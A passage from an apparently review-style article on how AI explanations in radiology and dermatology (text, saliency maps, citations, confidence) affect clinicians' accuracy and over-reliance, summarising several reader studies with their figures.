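where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest possible difference between the two groups in the probability of any outcome of $S$. Suppose the best possible cut-off on a confidence score catches 70% of erased lesions and 20% of intact ones, and no other use of the score separates them better. A rule based on that score can't have an ESG above 0.50, however often it refers cases.

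MedScope-4B also missed all 48 cases of pneumothorax, a finding that was rare in its training data, in X-rays from another collection. The first stage of training had included only four images with a marked pneumothorax, and the validation set had none, so validation had not revealed the problem. After retraining with 150 more patients with pneumothorax and 150 without, the model found 53 of 100 new cases.

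## How written explanations change clinicians' decisions

A clinician given a model's advice and a plausible explanation has to look at the image and decide whether to follow the advice. They can't test the explanation by swapping the X-ray or editing the model's reasoning. To find out whether the explanation helps, researchers have to test clinicians as well as models.

### Three ways to test explanations on people

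The easiest way to test an explanation is to ask people what they think of it. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), which introduced an NVIDIA model, two radiologists reported on ten X-rays, first alone, then with a list of the abnormalities the model had found, and finally with its full written reasoning. They rated their agreement that the reasoning described the key observations correctly at about 4.5 out of 5 on average. Abnormal X-rays took about 2.5 minutes with the reasoning and 5.5 without it, but the radiologists had already seen each X-ray twice before they were given the reasoning.

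They also mostly agreed that the AI had not biased them towards wrong conclusions, but people may not notice when a model has misled them. The test did not measure how their diagnoses changed when the model was wrong. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), which describes a model for CT scans, again relied on two radiologists, ten cases and a questionnaire.

An experimenter can instead ask people to predict the model's output on new cases, which is called a simulatability test. Rio-Torto and colleagues ran this test with CheXagent in place of a person. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) regard it as the closest measure of full transparency, but consider it of limited use in radiology, where predictions are nuanced and each explanation concerns one particular finding. They also cite earlier work in which people's preferences did not match how well they could predict a model.

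In a clinic, the most important measure is the clinician's accuracy with the model's help, because the patient's treatment depends on the clinician's final decision. A useful explanation leads the clinician to accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance.

Overall accuracy can hide over-reliance. Suppose the advice is right with probability $p$, and an explanation raises the clinician's accuracy by $g$ points when the advice is right and lowers it by $h$ points when it is wrong. The overall change is

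$$\Delta=p\,g-(1-p)\,h$$

Suppose an explanation raises clinicians' accuracy by 3 points when the model's advice is right and lowers it by 7 points when the advice is wrong. The overall change is then 0 for a model that is right 70% of the time and +2 points for one that is right 90% of the time, even though the explanation makes clinicians equally credulous in both cases. A study therefore has to report results for right and wrong advice separately.

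### The design of "Fool Me Once"

Kayser and colleagues tested 85 medical students and doctors, mostly from the UK and Romania, who all had some training in reading chest X-rays. The study was open to radiology trainees but not specialist radiologists, because the researchers wanted people who were likely to engage with the advice without depending on it completely.

Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions:

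1. The AI's advice alone, which was a single finding such as "Pneumonia".
2. The advice and a saliency map.
3. The advice and a natural language explanation.
4. The advice, a saliency map and a natural language explanation.

Participants also received the patient's context and rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The researchers told them that each condition used a different AI model, but one classifier supplied all the advice. The researchers chose the cases so that 70% of the advice was right. The written explanations came from a decoder trained on MIMIC-NLE, so they resembled what radiologists write.

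Three radiologists had decided beforehand whether each piece of advice was right. They also rated from 1 to 7 how much correct information each explanation contained. When the advice was wrong, they rated how correctly the explanation described findings relevant to that advice, so an explanation could score well even if the diagnosis was wrong. For example, a model might mistake a partly collapsed lung for pneumonia and mention an opacity in the left lower lobe. The opacity is really there, but mentioning it makes the wrong diagnosis more convincing. The study rated the explanations for factual correctness but did not test whether they were faithful.

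Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations at the median rating, which gives four cases:

| Case | Advice | Explanation | Example | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | Wrong | Less correct | The AI suggested atelectasis | Higher than with advice alone |
| Confusing | Right | Less correct | The AI suggested aspiration (inhaled material in the lungs) | Lower than with advice alone |
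| Misleading | Wrong | More correct | The AI suggested alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs) | Lower, because participants agreed with the AI |
| Convincing | Right | More correct | The AI suggested pneumonia | High, especially with text |

NVIDIA's chest X-ray model wrongly reported a pneumothorax and, when asked for its evidence, cited a chest drain. A radiologist who reads that reason has good grounds to reject the diagnosis.

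### What the participants did

Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions: no explanation, text alone, a saliency map alone, and text with a map. When the advice was wrong, however, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a map alone. In the misleading cases, text made them 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than no explanation did.

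The same readiness to trust text helped participants in the confusing cases, where the advice was right but the explanation was poor. Accuracy with text alone was 6.6 points higher than with a map and 5.7 points higher than with both. Participants seem to have accepted the text without giving much weight to its quality.

When the explanation and the advice were both right or both wrong, the combination of text and map did best, beating no explanation by 6.3 points, a map alone by 4.5 and text alone by 7.1. Based on the reported figures, participants were right in about 84% of these cases with the combination and in 76.5% with text alone.

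An incorrect saliency map may be easier to recognise than an incorrect written explanation, because a heat map over the wrong part of the chest is visibly wrong, while a sentence about the wrong finding can still read well. When participants correctly rejected the AI's advice, they rated the maps as more useful the less correct the maps were. Their ratings of the text did not show this pattern.

A hospital can't easily use the 6.3-point benefit, because a clinician doesn't know in advance whether an explanation is revealing or misleading. When explanation and advice did not match, the combination lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and a map alone lowered it by 4.9. Training on radiologists' sentences may produce more misleading cases, since it teaches a model to give sensible reasons whatever the diagnosis. After Kayser and colleagues corrected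 for the number of comparisons, some effects were no longer significant, but the benefit of the combination in the matching cases remained.

Participants nevertheless preferred text. Its average rank was 1.85, where 1 is best, compared with 2.05 for the combination, 2.98 for no explanation and 3.11 for a saliency map. They thought the model with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both were the same classifier. A developer relying only on preferences would have chosen text alone. Reading the text also raised the average time per X-ray from 36.0 to 42.8 seconds.

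The classifier was weak by today's standards, with an AUROC of 0.75. A better model would give users fewer wrong answers to follow, but they might also check it less. The participants' lack of specialist training is a larger limitation, because a radiologist may be better at noticing when a sentence doesn't match the image.

### Do radiologists over-rely on text?

Radiologists can follow wrong advice even when it comes with no explanation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested BI-RADS categories for 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence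 reader performance on mammography* reports a 2026 experiment in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. A fair test of written explanations therefore has to compare them with the same advice without an explanation.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks et al., 2026) compared different forms of GPT-4 output in an experiment with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 published cases, which combined a short clinical description with CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or as step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

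| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 90.8% | 30.4% |

The last two columns cover cases in which the explanation and the diagnosis were both right or both wrong. They count every match between the radiologist's diagnosis and GPT-4's, including matches that would have occurred without the AI.

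Step-by-step reasoning produced the best results, beating the single diagnosis by 7.2 points overall, but GPT-4 was itself 5 points more accurate when it reasoned. The reasoning format still did better in an analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the output, but it had no significant benefit in an analysis restricted to cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. GPT-4's reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis in only four of the 20 cases, so the 30.4% figure is imprecise.

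Spitzer and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets radiologists check the advice. Their data only partly support this, because radiologists followed a correct diagnosis slightly more often when the reasoning for it was wrong (94.0%) than when it was correct (90.8%). Errors in the reasoning should have made radiologists more doubtful if they had been checking it closely.

A smaller study, described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, found clearer signs of over-reliance. Song and colleagues had ten readers diagnose 100 chest cases with OpenAI models. GPT-5 got 76% of cases right from radiologists' descriptions of the images, while GPT-4o got 27% right from the images themselves. When the model was wrong, a better-written rationale multiplied the odds that a reader would accept its suggestion by 1.71. A reader who would otherwise accept 30%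 of wrong suggestions would then accept about 42%.

The model's persuasive rationales misled readers in one case and helped them in another. In the first, the patient had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, but the model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma. Its rationale accurately described a well-defined nodule with strong, uneven enhancement, and four of five readers accepted the suggestion. In the second, the model correctly suggested mucormycosis, a fungal infection, and gave an excellent rationale. Three of five readers had started with the wrong diagnosis, and all five ended with the right one.

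The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Spitzer and colleagues compared reasoning with almost no reasoning, while Song and colleagues compared good rationales with poor ones. Persuasive rationales could mislead more readers and poor ones fewer, leaving the average unchanged. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar average from an experiment on advice from multimodal AI. Written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a significant difference.

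The effect of following a model's advice also depends on whether the model or the clinician is better at the task. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists that Spitzer and colleagues tested, so following it more often would have raised their scores. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, two radiologists were more accurate than every system on a balanced set of X-rays, so deferring to a system would have made them less accurate.

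### How much expertise protects

Expertise reduces over-reliance in most of these studies. In Song and colleagues' study, greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54). A 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* of explanations for skin diagnoses, with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians, found a larger contrast. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that text from a language model raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right, the largest improvement of any format, but harmed them when it was wrong. Lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

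MIT IMES states that wrong advice did not mislead the physicians. Columbia DBMI gives a slightly different account, in which the effect shrinks sharply with clinical training but does not disappear. The physicians did best with a prediction without an explanation, the opposite of what Spitzer and colleagues found among radiologists. The tasks differed, and a primary care physician looking at a skin lesion has less specialist knowledge to check an explanation against than a radiologist reading a CT scan. The text format and the AI model also differed, so the two experiments can't show which difference explains the opposite results.

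### Adding a map to the text

Linking advice to a place in the image gives a clinician something to check. "Fool Me Once" supports adding a map, but results from other experiments are mixed on whether maps help people reject wrong advice.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study by Pesapane and colleagues in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one BI-RADS category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* covers an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, who gave clinicians advice from deliberately biased models. The third comparison in the table, from a press release by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), is between "local" explanations, which mark the relevant part of a chest X-ray, and "global" ones, which show similar images from earlier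 cases.

| Study | Measure, when the advice was wrong or biased | Without a map | With a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesapane and colleagues | Wrong advice followed | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Clinicians' accuracy | 61.7% | 63.9% (not significant) |
| RSNA | Physicians' accuracy | 26.1% (similar images) | 23.6% |

The large benefit in the mammography study may come partly from its design. Pesapane and colleagues altered the recommendation after the model had made it, so the heat map may still have reflected the original output. When a model is actually wrong, its heat map reflects the mistake. The radiologists also saw the heat maps in their third and last session with the same mammograms, although the sessions were at least a month apart.

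In the RSNA study, when the advice was right, participants were more accurate if they saw the region marked (92.8%) than if they saw similar images (85.3%). Marking the region also led them to trust the advice faster whether or not it was right, so a map, too, can persuade people to trust wrong advice.

Evidence on text tied to marked regions is also mixed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) gave 76 dermatologists an AI's diagnoses of 16 skin lesions, first alone and then with dermatological terms linked to areas of the image. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. It improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The dermatologists had already seen the images once, so some of the gain may come from practice. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in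 diagnosing melanoma*, an earlier study with 116 participants, found that similar explanations made clinicians more confident and more trusting but no more accurate.

### Stating uncertainty and reading first

A model could also warn the clinician when it is unsure. Song and colleagues found that readers were much more likely to use the advice appropriately when the model was confident (odds ratio 3.82). This association doesn't show that displaying low confidence would make readers reject a wrong answer. Offering several diagnoses, another way to express doubt, had the worst result in an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, with radiologists following 80.0% of the wrong diagnoses at the top of the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of other diagnoses.

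Pesapane and colleagues recommend that radiologists read the image and record their impression before they see the AI's output, but their own figures show little benefit from the order alone. Radiologists followed 36.1% of the wrong recommendations when the AI came first and 33.9% when it came after their own reading. Recording the first impression does at least let a hospital find the cases where the AI led a radiologist to change a right answer to a wrong one.

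In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians text-only dermatology questions. The physicians first answered the questions alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites medical sources, and judged whether the citations supported it. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The advice led them to correct 110 wrong answers, but they also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

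The citations strongly affected which advice they followed, or at least predicted it:

| Situation | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

The physicians judged the citations themselves, so those who already found an answer convincing may have been more willing to see support for it. Relying on citations was still reasonable on average, because CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question saw support in at least one source, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But in the 23 cases where a source seemed to support a wrong answer, the physicians lost 15 right answers by relying on citations.
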